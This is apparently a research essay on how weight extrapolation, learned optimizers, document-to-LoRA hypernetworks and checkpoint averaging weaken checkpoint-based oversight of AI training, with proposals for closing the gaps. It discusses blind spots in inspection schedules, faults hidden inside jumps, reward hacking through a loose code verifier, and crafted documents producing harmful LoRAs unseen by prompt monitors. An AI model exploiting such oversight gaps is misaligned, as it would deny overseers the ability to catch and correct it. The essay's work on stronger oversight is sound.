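When the largest model's weights are extrapolated from 50 steps of training to step 1,000, it does far worse than it did before any reinforcement learning. Using more steps fixes this, but it makes the results worse for the 4-billion-weight model. There is no rule yet for choosing the number of steps, so a trainer has to find a good one by testing. The results also depend on the type of curve fitted. When Wei and colleagues fitted a cubic curve instead of a line to 75 steps of the smallest model's training, its predicted score was 17.8% at step 200 and 0.1% at step 500.

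An overseer would notice if a jump left the model unable to do math. A jump that preserves the benchmark score but damages something else is harder to catch, because a trainer who picks the window by benchmark score has checked only that score.

### How straight the paths are

Extrapolating weights along a straight line should work only if they follow one during training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training. It measured the fit by R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line fits no better than a constant. In twelve reinforcement learning runs, on models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87, excluding weights that never changed.

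The outputs followed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to each token in a fixed set of written solutions. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a second look at a problem, became steadily more likely.

In a supervised fine-tuning run, the median R² was only 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for log-probabilities. That run used different data and a learning rate a hundred to a thousand times higher, so the comparison is confounded. But Cai and colleagues also found that the strongest direction neither dominated nor moved predictably in supervised fine-tuning and distillation.

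R² can make a path look straighter than it is. A weight that moves at random has an R² of about 0.44 on average, because most random walks end up some way from where they began. By this measure, the supervised run looks about as straight as a random walk, and the reinforcement learning runs are clearly straighter. Wei and colleagues report an R² above 0.98 for most tensors for movement along RELEX's main direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because RELEX picks the direction after seeing the path. The same calculation on a random walk in very many dimensions gives about 0.96.

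A better test compares the predicted weights with those that real training reached. Wei and colleagues did this for the smallest model, using a 75-step window. If the path were straight, the predicted and real changes would have a cosine similarity of 1 and the same length. At step 500 the similarity was 0.35, and the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the real one. A pure random walk would give almost the same result, a similarity of 0.35 and a length ratio of about 2.5.

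Most of the movement in that run therefore looks like noise. It can't all have been noise, because the predicted model was as accurate as the trained one, and moving the weights in a random direction would not achieve that. The most likely explanation is that the weights had a small, steady drift that improved the answers, along with much larger random movement that hardly affected them. Hoy and colleagues found the same kind of harmless random movement in evolution strategies.

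This would also explain the long-range failures. In real training, random movement grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Extrapolation carries the noise left over from the window forward as if it were drift, so the error grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually does damage. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they extrapolated from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on a competition-math exam rose until about step 900 and then fell.

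Two equally accurate models can be strikingly far apart, which matters to an overseer. From those figures, the distance between the predicted and real step-500 models was about 2.5 times the distance between the real model and its starting point.

### Noisy rewards

In RLVR, a single reward for the final answer applies to every token that led to it. Training therefore discourages correct steps in a wrong answer and encourages mistakes that the model recovered from in a right one. Wang and colleagues argue that these misplaced rewards and penalties mostly cancel over many answers, leaving a steady push towards the patterns that successful answers most often share.

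Their mathematical version assumes that the weights stay close to where they started, so that a given change in the weights keeps having nearly the same effect. GRPO's gradient then stays close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v_R$$

where p is the share of answers that are correct. The vector v_R is the average direction in weight space that would make the starting model's successful answers more likely. It never changes, so the path is straight. The factor in front rises from 0.5 when 20% of answers are correct to 2 when 80% are, so with plain gradient descent the model would speed up along the line. Adam would even out much of this, because it largely ignores the overall size of the gradient.

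Wang and colleagues ruled out three simpler explanations. The paths stayed about as straight with a tenfold higher learning rate, with plain stochastic gradient descent in place of AdamW, and with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Making RLVR less noisy would have taken too much computing, so they instead made supervised fine-tuning noisier by reversing the training signal on randomly chosen tokens, which pushed the model away from some correct words. Median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added more noise. The rise supports the noise explanation, but 0.58 is well below the R² of the reinforcement learning runs, so noise is probably only part of the cause.

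If later training mostly strengthens changes that began in the first steps, early inspections can show a lot about where a run is going. But Wang and colleagues found that the weights stop moving in straight lines near entropy collapse, when a model concentrates nearly all its probability on a few ways of answering. They also expect the path to bend when the trainer changes the mix of problems. In both cases, an extrapolated jump would continue in the old direction.

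### Re-grounding

One remedy is to make shorter jumps and take ordinary gradient steps between them. Wang and colleagues call this re-grounding. In each cycle, the trainer takes m gradient steps, works out the average change per step, and then applies that average n times:

$$\theta_{\text{after}} = \theta_m + \frac{n}{m}\,(\theta_m - \theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ and θₘ are the weights at the start and end of the cycle's gradient steps. The (20,100) schedule has 20 gradient steps followed by 100 projected ones, so the jump is five times as long as the movement over the gradient steps.

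On AIME24, a set of competition-math problems, this schedule passed 38% accuracy after 180 gradient steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. Those 180 steps covered nine cycles of 120 nominal steps each, or 1,080 in total, which is close to the 1,100 that ordinary training took. A gentler (100,100) schedule reached 40% in 900 gradient steps, 1.6 times faster than ordinary training.

Raising the learning rate doesn't have the same effect as extrapolating weights. When Wang and colleagues raised it tenfold, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 42% to 32%. A single gradient is mostly noise, and its correlation with the main direction in which the weights move is below 0.03, so a higher learning rate mostly amplifies the noise. Re-grounding first averages over 20 steps, which cancels some of the noise before extrapolation amplifies the rest.

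The speed-up is less certain outside math. With the same number of gradient steps, re-grounding beat ordinary training on all three math benchmarks at each of four training lengths. On a coding benchmark, it was slightly better at two lengths and slightly worse at the other two. Wang and colleagues also used a different schedule, (300,600), for one of the four lengths, so the schedule may need tuning.

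An oversight schedule that counts only gradient steps fails here. An overseer that inspected every 999 gradient steps, as in Hubinger's scheme with r = 1,000, would never have inspected the 180-step run, even though the model made about 1,100 steps' worth of progress. Including projected steps would correct the count, but there would still be no checkpoints inside the jumps.

### NExt's objection

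In *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that weights move in straight lines during RLVR. They fitted lines to the strongest direction of each weight matrix's change over the first ten checkpoints of a run, then used those lines to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, meaning the prediction was worse than using the average of the values it was trying to predict.

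The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two groups measured different things. Wang and colleagues scored their lines on the same checkpoints they fitted them to, while Chen and colleagues scored theirs on later checkpoints, which is much harder. For example, a line fitted to a whole random walk often fits tolerably, but a line fitted only to the first part is no use for predicting the rest. The real values also change little over only five checkpoints, so a small error is enough to make R² negative.

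Both results are consistent with a weak drift in the weights amid a lot of noise. The exact position of most weights is hard to predict, but a prediction that gets the drift roughly right can still produce an accurate model. For an overseer that wants to predict a future checkpoint's internals, Chen and colleagues' result is better evidence than the high R² values because it tests prediction.

The paper's own method, NExt, replaces straight-line extrapolation with a small neural network. The trainer runs 150 steps of LoRA training and saves a checkpoint every ten steps. From these checkpoints, the network learns how the strongest directions change over 50 steps. The trainer then applies the network's predicted change, multiplied by 1.5, and finishes with 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. On a 14-billion-weight model, NExt averaged 28.3% on five math benchmarks after 250 real steps,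 compared with 27.7% after 400 steps of full fine-tuning. The final 100 steps serve much the same purpose as re-grounding.

### Extrapolating between two verifiers

Extrapolation can also use models from different training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon et al., 2026) extrapolated between models trained on competitive programming with different verifiers, the programs that decide which answers earn a reward. A strict verifier ran every test, including large inputs that a slow program can't handle in time. A loose one ran only small tests, so a model could earn the reward with a slow, brute-force program. Doing so is a mild form of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

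The loosely and strictly trained models solved about the same number of hard problems, but the loose model wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, and the strict model wrote more that gave wrong answers. Mixing their weights gave intermediate behaviour, as expected from other research on mixing. More surprisingly, extrapolating the weights past the strict model reduced the time and memory failures further than any training run had, and extrapolating past the loose model increased them.

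In the main experiment, extrapolating past either model by up to half the distance between them barely changed the share of problems solved. Models extrapolated much further often ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer. At twice the distance from the loose model to the strict one, correct programs still ran 1.14 times faster on average than the strict model's.

The total stayed flat, but the set of solved problems changed a lot. Across the whole range, on 47% of the hard problems, some mixtures succeeded and others failed. Two mixtures at opposite ends shared only about 55% of their solved problems. A trainer who approved a jump because the score held steady would have missed these changes.

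These experiments also show that moving a model's weights along a single direction can strengthen or weaken an unwanted behaviour. If a model has begun learning to exploit its verifier in the first 20 steps of a cycle, the jump that follows will probably strengthen that behaviour.

### No safety tests so far

No published study appears to have tested extrapolated checkpoints for safety. The work on RELEX, NExt and re-grounding measured only math or coding performance, and AlphaRL added only science questions. ExPO came a little closer by testing whether models repeat common human falsehoods, but this was one of six tests in a general suite whose average score rose slightly. None of these results shows whether extrapolation preserves a model's refusals, honesty or behaviour on rare prompts.

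The nearest evidence comes from Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They took fully trained models and kept only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix, scaled up to the size of the full change. Scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fell by about 4 points in four of the five models and rose by 21 points in the fifth, which had also had supervised fine-tuning.

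Scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 3 points in the same four models, so much of the loss may not be specific to safety. Ye and colleagues didn't extrapolate any weights, but AlphaRL builds its jumps from the same kind of simplified matrix, so its models could plausibly have similar losses. RELEX keeps a more complicated pattern of change, so it is harder to say whether the result applies to it.

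### What the overseer can still inspect

A jump breaks the first of the four conditions, that the weights move only a little at each step. Whether it breaks the second, that behaviour changes little between inspections, depends on how much the model was changing before the jump. In the earlier example, a model's chance of complying with a harmful request depends on a score. Suppose 20 gradient steps raise the score from −5 to −4, so that compliance goes from 0.7% to 1.8%. An overseer testing a few dozen prompts could easily miss that change. If the score keeps rising in proportion, a jump five times as long as those 20 steps takes it to +1, and compliance to 73%.

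But the same regularity can help the overseer, because it can extrapolate too. It can compare the log-probabilities of an old and a new checkpoint and exaggerate the difference:

$$\log p_{\text{amplified}} = \log p_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}) - \log Z$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a dangerous token has a probability of 0.01% in the old checkpoint and 0.1% in the new one. With α = 2, its amplified probability is about 10%, before the correction for Z, so it should turn up in a small sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the technique in the other direction, going back past the base model to bring out failures that fine-tuning has made rare. Anthropic has a section on it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites. An overseer could run such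 a test before a jump, to see what the jump is likely to magnify.

The third condition is that the overseer's tools still work. Wang and colleagues found that activations also change almost linearly during RLVR, so a linear probe's score on a fixed prompt should drift steadily, and an overseer could correct for the drift. This holds for checkpoints that training reached. An extrapolated checkpoint can lie far from those, and nobody seems to have tested probes on such checkpoints.

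The fourth condition, that nothing dangerous can arise and become hidden within one interval, is the most important. A jump removes the checkpoints that Hubinger's binary search needs, but it follows a known straight line, so the overseer can still compute the weights at any point along it and inspect the skipped models. If the model at the far end is unacceptable, the trainer can make a shorter jump. No training happens during the jump, so no gradient rewards the model for getting past the overseer. A jump can still carry a hidden fault across a threshold, but the fault must come from earlier gradient steps or from noise that the jump magnifies.

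The points along the line show only what the jump did, not how a behaviour would have developed under continued training, because ordinary training would have produced different checkpoints. An overseer can use them to look for the point where a fault appears, but they help less with Hubinger's harder case, where the overseer needs to know why a model learned to predict the overseer's objections.

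## Learned optimizers and networks that write weights

NExt used a small neural network to predict where a training run was heading, but a standard optimizer still took the ordinary steps. A learned optimizer is a trained network that takes those steps itself, using gradients as input and outputting a change for each weight. A hypernetwork outputs weights for another network directly, without optimization steps. Recent hypernetworks can take a document as input and produce a LoRA for it in a single pass.

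A learned optimizer still leaves an overseer a series of checkpoints, but no person wrote the rule that leads from one to the next. A hypernetwork leaves no intermediate checkpoints, but its change is applied on top of a base model that stays intact.

### How to train an optimizer

Meta-training, the process that produces a learned optimizer, has an inner loop and an outer loop:

1. Pick a small problem, such as classifying tiny images, and give a small model random weights.
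2. In the inner loop, train that model with the current rule and record its loss.
3. Do the same with slightly altered versions of the rule.
4. In the outer loop, move the rule towards the versions that gave lower losses, then start again on another problem.

Computing an exact gradient through thousands of inner steps tends to give a very noisy result, so researchers usually estimate it with evolution strategies, the method Hoy and colleagues used on a language model. With noise ε added to the rule's own weights φ in one run and subtracted in another, the estimate from the two outer losses L is

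$$\frac{L(\phi+\epsilon) - L(\phi-\epsilon)}{2\sigma^2}\,\epsilon$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Researchers average this over many random choices of ε.

Most such rules handle one weight at a time. The rule typically takes in the weight's value, its current gradient, running averages of the gradient over several time spans, and a running average of the squared gradient. It outputs the amount to subtract from the weight. Because the rule applies the same small network to every weight, one meta-trained on models with a few thousand weights can also train a model with a billion. The rule receives no text and no information about what a weight does in the model.

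### VeLO and Celo2

The largest effort of this kind is *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which used about 4,000 TPU-months for meta-training. A TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that this was roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. The optimizer in *Celo2* took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train.

| | VeLO | Celo2 |
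|---|---|---|
| Meta-training compute | 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Meta-training problems | Many kinds of image, language and other models | Four sets of 8-by-8-pixel images |
| What the outer loop minimizes | Loss at the end of training | Average loss during training |
| Step size | Set by the network | Set by the user |
| Receives the fraction of training completed | Yes | No |
| Largest language model tested | 8 billion weights, unstable | 1.3 billion weights, stable |

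For each tensor, VeLO uses a larger network that takes summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and outputs the weights of a tiny network. The tiny network updates the tensor's individual weights, so VeLO itself contains a hypernetwork. Within a single model, VeLO's step sizes for different tensors differed by up to a factor of a million.

VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on every one of 83 small test problems, and was more than four times as fast on about half of them. But in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) found that it had no consistent advantage over five ordinary optimizers at default settings on four larger standard problems. VeLO was also sensitive to the total number of training steps, the one number a user has to supply. A smaller number helped it reach the target loss on one problem but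 made it miss the target on another. VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers above about 500 million weights.

Celo2's predecessor, Celo, learned its own step-size schedule and did not generalize to large models, so Moudgil and colleagues let the user set the step size in Celo2. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, Celo2 reached a lower loss than VeLO and a tuned AdamW. On an image classifier, it matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. Its advantage over Muon was negligible, with a loss of 3.3559 against 3.3564 on a 124-million-weight language model, and it needed Muon's usual scaling factor to reach that loss.

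Moudgil and colleagues also tracked the length of the weight vector while training the image classifier. Celo2's curve looked like AdamW's, while VeLO's was more complicated. They attribute the difference to VeLO's meta-training, which optimized only for a low final loss.

Meta-training rewarded VeLO only for the finished model, so the intermediate models didn't have to be good or resemble it. Metz and colleagues report that the loss may level off or even rise in the middle of a run, then drop steeply just before the end. With evenly spaced inspections, much of the learning could therefore happen in the last interval. Celo2's meta-training target counts the loss at every step, which should make its intermediate checkpoints a better guide to the final model.

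VeLO is also a poor fit for a scheme that starts from a trusted pretrained model. During meta-training, it only trained models from random weights, and when Metz and colleagues used it on a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately spiked.

### Why the learning rate fixes Celo2's step length

For each table of weights P, Celo2 does the following:

1. It runs the small network on every weight's inputs, which gives a table of proposed changes.
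2. It equalizes the strengths of that table's directions, as Muon does. Call the result D.
3. It divides D by the root-mean-square (RMS) size of its entries, so that a typical entry is 1.
4. It multiplies by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from P, along with a small weight-decay term that shrinks the weights.

As a formula, with λ for the strength of the decay:

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\frac{D}{\mathrm{RMS}(D)} - \eta\lambda P$$

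If the network's outputs were all a hundred times larger, the division would cancel the difference. A tensor of n weights therefore moves a distance of η√n before weight decay, whatever the network proposes. For a million weights and a learning rate of 0.001, that is

$$0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$$

If the weights are typically 0.02 in size, the tensor's length is 20, and the step is 5% of that. Weight decay at λ = 0.1 moves the tensor by only another 0.002. Real learning rates can be much lower. The peak rate for the 1.3-billion-weight model was 0.00002, which would move the same tensor by 0.02, or 0.1% of its length.

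Dividing by the RMS also improved the optimizer. In tests of a simpler version of Celo2 on a 30-million-weight language model, the loss was 3.81 with the division and 3.96 without it. Adding the division only after meta-training gave a loss of 3.99, so the network has to be meta-trained with the division to benefit from it.

Celo2 doesn't consistently take longer steps than AdamW. If AdamW typically moves a weight by 0.2 times its learning rate, the figure assumed in Muon's usual scaling, Celo2's peak steps were about half as long as AdamW's on the 1.3-billion-weight model, a fifth as long on the 124-million-weight one, and more than twice as long on the image classifier.

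### What the step length does not limit

The formula lets an overseer calculate in advance the farthest the weights can move, but this limit is loose over many steps. If 999 steps at a rate of 0.00002 all pointed the same way, the million-weight tensor could move by as much as 20, which equals its starting length.

Equalizing the directions tightens the limit on how much a step of a given length can change the matrix's output. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a step of length 1 spread evenly over 1,000 directions has a strength of about 0.032 in each, so it can change the output by at most about 3% of the input's length. A step of the same length in a single direction could change it by 100% of the input's length.

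Neither limit determines which behaviours change, because the network still sets the direction of the update. In the earlier example, a model went from nearly always refusing a harmful request to nearly always complying when its weights moved a distance of only 0.01. One peak step in the 1.3-billion-weight run moves a million-weight tensor twice that distance.

Celo2's steps stay the same length until the user lowers the learning rate, whereas Adam's shrink when successive gradients disagree. An overseer who logged the size of each Celo2 step could not tell from it whether the gradients still pointed in a consistent direction.

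Learned rules can also change weights that have never received a gradient from any training example. Plain gradient descent and Adam change such weights only through weight decay. Celo2's network also takes the weight's own value as an input, so it can output a nonzero change even when all the gradient inputs are zero. Weights that respond only to a certain twenty-digit string could therefore drift even if the string never appears in the training data. This drift is much more likely to add noise than to create a coherent dangerous response, but the string's absence from the data no longer rules out such a response.

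### Recombining past gradients

A learned optimizer from October 2026 has the opposite strengths. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, store averages of past gradients from separate stretches of training. A network of 37,389 weights, meta-trained in 0.87 GPU-hours, decides how to combine them for each group of up to 256 weights:

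$$\Delta\theta = -s \sum_h a_h S_h$$

S_h is the stored average for stretch h. The shares a_h are never negative and add up to 1, and s sets the overall scale. Suppose a weight's stored averages are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.11, so with s = 0.01 the weight falls by 0.0011.

Every step is thus a mixture of gradients from the data, and a weight that has never had a gradient doesn't change. But the network sets s, so the user no longer controls the length of the step. As with a momentum buffer, a trainer who returns to an earlier checkpoint has to restore the gradient history too. Otherwise the network could give gradients from bad data a larger share of a much later step.

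On twelve small test problems, this optimizer improved on Adam at its default settings by an average of 5.3%, compared with 4.5% for VeLO. Celo2, in its recommended configuration, did 6% worse than Adam, so the rankings depend on the test. Choi and colleagues also report a tie with Adam on BERT-Base, a language model of about 110 million weights. The tie is weak evidence, because both optimizers ended with a loss of 7.41, about twice what they reached on a version of the model 25 times smaller, so probably neither trained the larger one properly.

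### Learned optimizers in large training runs

Hand-designed optimizers are still the dominant choice in practice, according to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method improves on the learned optimizer Celo2 by having it imitate Muon at the start of meta-training, then gradually shifting the target to a low loss. The resulting optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Other learned optimizers have narrower uses. For example, *L-SR1* (Lifshitz, Zuler and colleagues, 2026) presents one that estimates the curvature of the loss, and tests it on fitting 3D body models to photographs.

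For now, Muon matters more than learned optimizers to the oversight of large runs. That could change quickly, since meta-training now takes only a few GPU-hours and the remaining obstacle is getting the learned update rules to work well on large models.

In the imitation stage, Huang and colleagues score the learned rule partly by the cosine similarity between its step and Muon's. A trainer could log the same number during a real run, which would take little compute, and look more closely whenever the two steps pointed in very different directions. A low score might only mean that the learned rule had found a better step, but it would show the overseer where experience with Muon is no longer a guide.

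### From a document to a LoRA in one pass

Fine-tuning a LoRA on a document takes a separate training run for each document. Hypernetworks replace these runs with a single meta-training stage. *Text-to-LoRA* (2025) turns a task description into a LoRA, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) does the same with a document. Several successors appeared in 2026. *SHINE* is meant to handle any meaningful text, *Code2LoRA* takes a whole code repository, and *LatentSkill* takes written instructions for AI agents.

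Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, describe a typical design:

1. The frozen base model reads the document, and the method collects its activations from every layer.
2. The hypernetwork turns those activations into a LoRA for the base model.
3. The developer adds the LoRA to the frozen weights, scaled by a strength α.
4. The adapted model answers questions without the document in its prompt.

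Meta-training changes only the hypernetwork's weights. The base model answers the same questions with the document in its context, and the hypernetwork learns to minimize the KL divergence between the two sets of answers.

With this training method, the adapted model should behave like the base model with the document in its prompt. Anyone can run the base model that way, so an overseer can compare the two. Zhong and colleagues found that the adapted model answers less well than one that reads the document, so a difference on a sensitive question is a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault.

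The comparison is weaker when the hypernetwork learns from other examples. *LatentSkill* fine-tuned its hypernetwork on records of OpenAI's o3 model completing tasks. An 8-billion-weight model completed 74.3% of a set of simulated household tasks with the resulting LoRAs, compared with 52.9% when the same instructions were in its prompt. Such a LoRA evidently adds something to the instructions, and prompting the base model with those instructions doesn't reveal what was added.

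### Weight updates from written feedback

*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) used a hypernetwork as a kind of optimizer. When an agent fails a task, a supervising model (which can be the agent itself) writes down what went wrong. The hypernetwork converts that feedback into a new LoRA, and the agent tries again, up to ten times. Each LoRA replaces the last, and the base weights never change.

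With a 4-billion-weight model, the success rate on household tasks was 64.7% on the first attempt and 92.7% within ten attempts. Putting the feedback in the prompt instead gave 78.8%.

Incremental oversight was designed for changes during training, but these changes happen while the model is in use. An agent can use ten different sets of weights on one task, and inspections scheduled by training steps would never happen. An overseer would have to count new LoRAs instead, and inspect them quickly enough not to delay the agent.

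### An unusual geometry

Generated LoRAs look quite different from trained ones. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on the same passages. They trained one group of LoRAs to predict each passage's text and another to answer questions about it.

| Base model | How the LoRAs were made | Average length | Average cosine similarity | Share in strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
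| Gemma2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | Trained on text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Trained on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | *SHINE* | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

The cosine similarity compares LoRAs for different passages. Trained LoRAs were almost at right angles to each other, while those from *SHINE* nearly all pointed the same way. The last column gives the share of the LoRAs' total squared length that lies along one common direction.

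Most of what *SHINE* writes is therefore the same for every passage. If the LoRAs are all about equally long, a similarity of 0.888 leaves 11.2% of the squared length for whatever is specific to the passage. That part has a length of about

$$209.4 \times \sqrt{0.112} \approx 70$$

which is still eight times the length of a LoRA trained on the text. The shared part can't explain all of the difference in size.

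An overseer could inspect the shared part once, as a change to the base model, and then concentrate on what each document adds. Ordinary LoRA tuning often makes probes less accurate, and generated LoRAs move the weights further. Yang and colleagues measured only geometry and question answering, so probes would need their own tests. If the shared part causes most of the lost accuracy, a probe refitted with a few generated LoRAs in place might work with the others.

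### Removing or scaling the change

A generated LoRA has no training history, so the overseer has no earlier step to return to and no record of how a behaviour developed. The overseer does have the unchanged base model, which can serve as the trusted earlier checkpoint. Removing the LoRA restores that model exactly, as long as the developer has kept the two separate, but it doesn't reverse anything the adapted model has already done.

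The overseer can also make intermediate models by lowering the strength α. *LatentSkill* varies α this way, and setting it to zero restores the base model. If a fault appears at full strength, a binary search over α can find where it begins. As with an extrapolated jump, this doesn't explain why the fault occurs.

### Inspecting the optimizer or hypernetwork itself

One approach is to inspect the tool once and then trust what it produces. This is fairly realistic for a rule like Celo2's, whose network has only a few hundred weights. A researcher could chart its output across a wide range of inputs, including all-zero gradients. VeLO is harder to study because its steps also depend on the training loss and the time remaining. Metz and colleagues call learned optimizers "often even more inscrutable than hand-designed optimizers". In one of their tests, VeLO did far better than the baseline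 in runs of up to about 150,000 steps but worse in runs of 200,000 or more, so a clean result on short runs is weak evidence about long ones.

Understanding an optimizer well doesn't show that the model it trains is safe. Celo2 follows the gradients it receives, so if the data or the reward encourages something harmful, the model will learn it efficiently even when the update rule is sound. The checkpoints therefore need the same inspections as before. Checking the optimizer mainly shows whether its steps have unusual properties that should change how often those inspections happen.

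The case for inspecting a hypernetwork is stronger, because it may write thousands of LoRAs and nobody is likely to examine each one fully. But its input can be any text, so rare triggers are a problem again. If an overseer tests the LoRAs from 10,000 documents and finds nothing wrong, the chance of at least one bad LoRA among the next 10,000 is still 50% under Hubinger's pessimistic starting assumption. Somebody could also write a document to produce a harmful LoRA. With *LatentSkill*, the source text no longer appears in the prompt, so a monitor that reads only prompts and answers would not see it.

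Combining the two seems more sensible. The developer could keep the source text with every LoRA and automatically check the LoRA's length, its similarity to the usual direction, and its answers to a few sensitive questions. The developer would then fully inspect any LoRA that looked unusual, and also some that looked normal, because a harmful LoRA might look normal on all three measures.

The hypernetwork can also have its own overseer. Developers train the hypernetwork with ordinary gradient steps, so they can save checkpoints, and it is often small compared with the model it modifies. The one in *vSFT* has 421 million trainable weights. After each update, the overseer can give the old and new versions the same documents, load the two LoRAs produced from each document into separate copies of the base model, and compare how the copies behave.

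## Averaging and merging models

Like a hypernetwork, arithmetic on existing weights changes a model without training it. Developers use "merging" to mean either averaging several checkpoints from a single training run or combining models from different runs, such as one fine-tuned on medicine and one on law. An average of checkpoints stays close to a training path that an overseer may have watched from the start, whereas a merge of separate models brings in changes from runs the overseer may never have seen.

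For checkpoints θ₁ to θ_N of one run, the average is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

where w_i is the share given to checkpoint i. For K models fine-tuned from the same starting weights θ₀, the standard formula is task arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

Each difference θ_k − θ₀ is a task vector, the total change that one fine-tuning run made to the weights. λ_k sets how much of that change to add. Setting every λ_k to 1/K averages the fine-tuned models, and setting them all to 1 adds every change in full.

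Merging methods designed for separately trained models can do badly on checkpoints from a single run. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) attributes this to each checkpoint containing the updates that produced the earlier ones. Simple averaging worked better in its tests. TIES, a popular method for merging separate models that trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts, did worse than using the last checkpoint alone.

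### Averaging instead of lowering the learning rate

Many developers pretrain language models on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, stays there for most of the run, and falls at the end. Performance improves sharply during the decay, so a developer who wants to know how good a half-trained model could be would normally start a side run with a falling learning rate. Averaging recent checkpoints gives a similar estimate with almost no extra compute.

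In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tested this on models of up to 200 billion weights. On a programming benchmark, averaging checkpoints from the constant-rate phase raised a 13-billion-weight model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 and a 100-billion-weight model's from 54.3 to 61.6. They also split one run at 1.4 trillion tokens into a branch that kept a constant learning rate and a branch that lowered it over the next 250 billion tokens. Averages from the constant-rate branch were well ahead of the other branch early on and about level with it later.

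The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 8 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights to about 80 billion tokens for one with 100 billion weights. Ten checkpoints at the wider spacing span about 720 billion tokens of training. Averaging could make a model worse early in pretraining, when the weights were still changing quickly.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, worked out why averaging resembles a falling learning rate. Each checkpoint equals an earlier one plus the updates in between. If g_i is the i-th update after checkpoint θ_n, and c_j is the share of the checkpoint j updates later, then

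$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \theta_n - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big(\sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j\Big)\, g_i$$

Averaging four checkpoints with equal weights scales the first update after the oldest checkpoint to 75% of its strength, the second to 50% and the third to 25%, like a learning rate that decays linearly. Unequal weights can imitate other decay curves.

The formula is exact for the updates that training made. A real decay would have changed the weights along the way, and therefore the gradients, so the two methods can produce different models. Tian and colleagues compared them on a model of 16.3 billion weights that had already seen 10.2 trillion tokens. After another 400 billion tokens, averaging scored 63.95 across a set of benchmarks and decay scored 62.67. Averaging remained ahead after supervised fine-tuning, at 64.07 against 62.90. But the averaged model had a slightly higher language-modelling loss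 (0.697 against 0.675), so averaging did not simply reproduce the decayed model.

### Base models that no gradient step produced

Developers have since used averaging on large production models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and averaged the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. During the constant-rate phase, the best of the three averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on average across 12 benchmarks. NVIDIA estimates that using averages instead of side runs could reduce pretraining compute by about 16% on a similar schedule.

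The advantage shrank during the final decay and had largely disappeared by the end, but the base model chosen for further training "was itself a 500B merge". At about 25 million tokens per step, that merge covers some 20,000 steps, or twenty of the 1,000-step oversight intervals in Hubinger's scheme. An overseer could have inspected every checkpoint in the run without seeing the weights that were later fine-tuned.

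The window can be much shorter. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, taken 25 steps apart, for a window of 125 steps. Some developers decide against averaging. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested several averages of its final checkpoints and found small gains in German, but kept an ordinary checkpoint as its main base model.

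Pretraining can also continue from averaged weights. Li and colleagues deliberately set the learning rate of a small model so high that its loss shot up and did not recover. They then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed training from the average, and the new run got past the point where the old one had failed. In a chain of trust, the averaged weights need their own inspection, even if all three checkpoints had passed.

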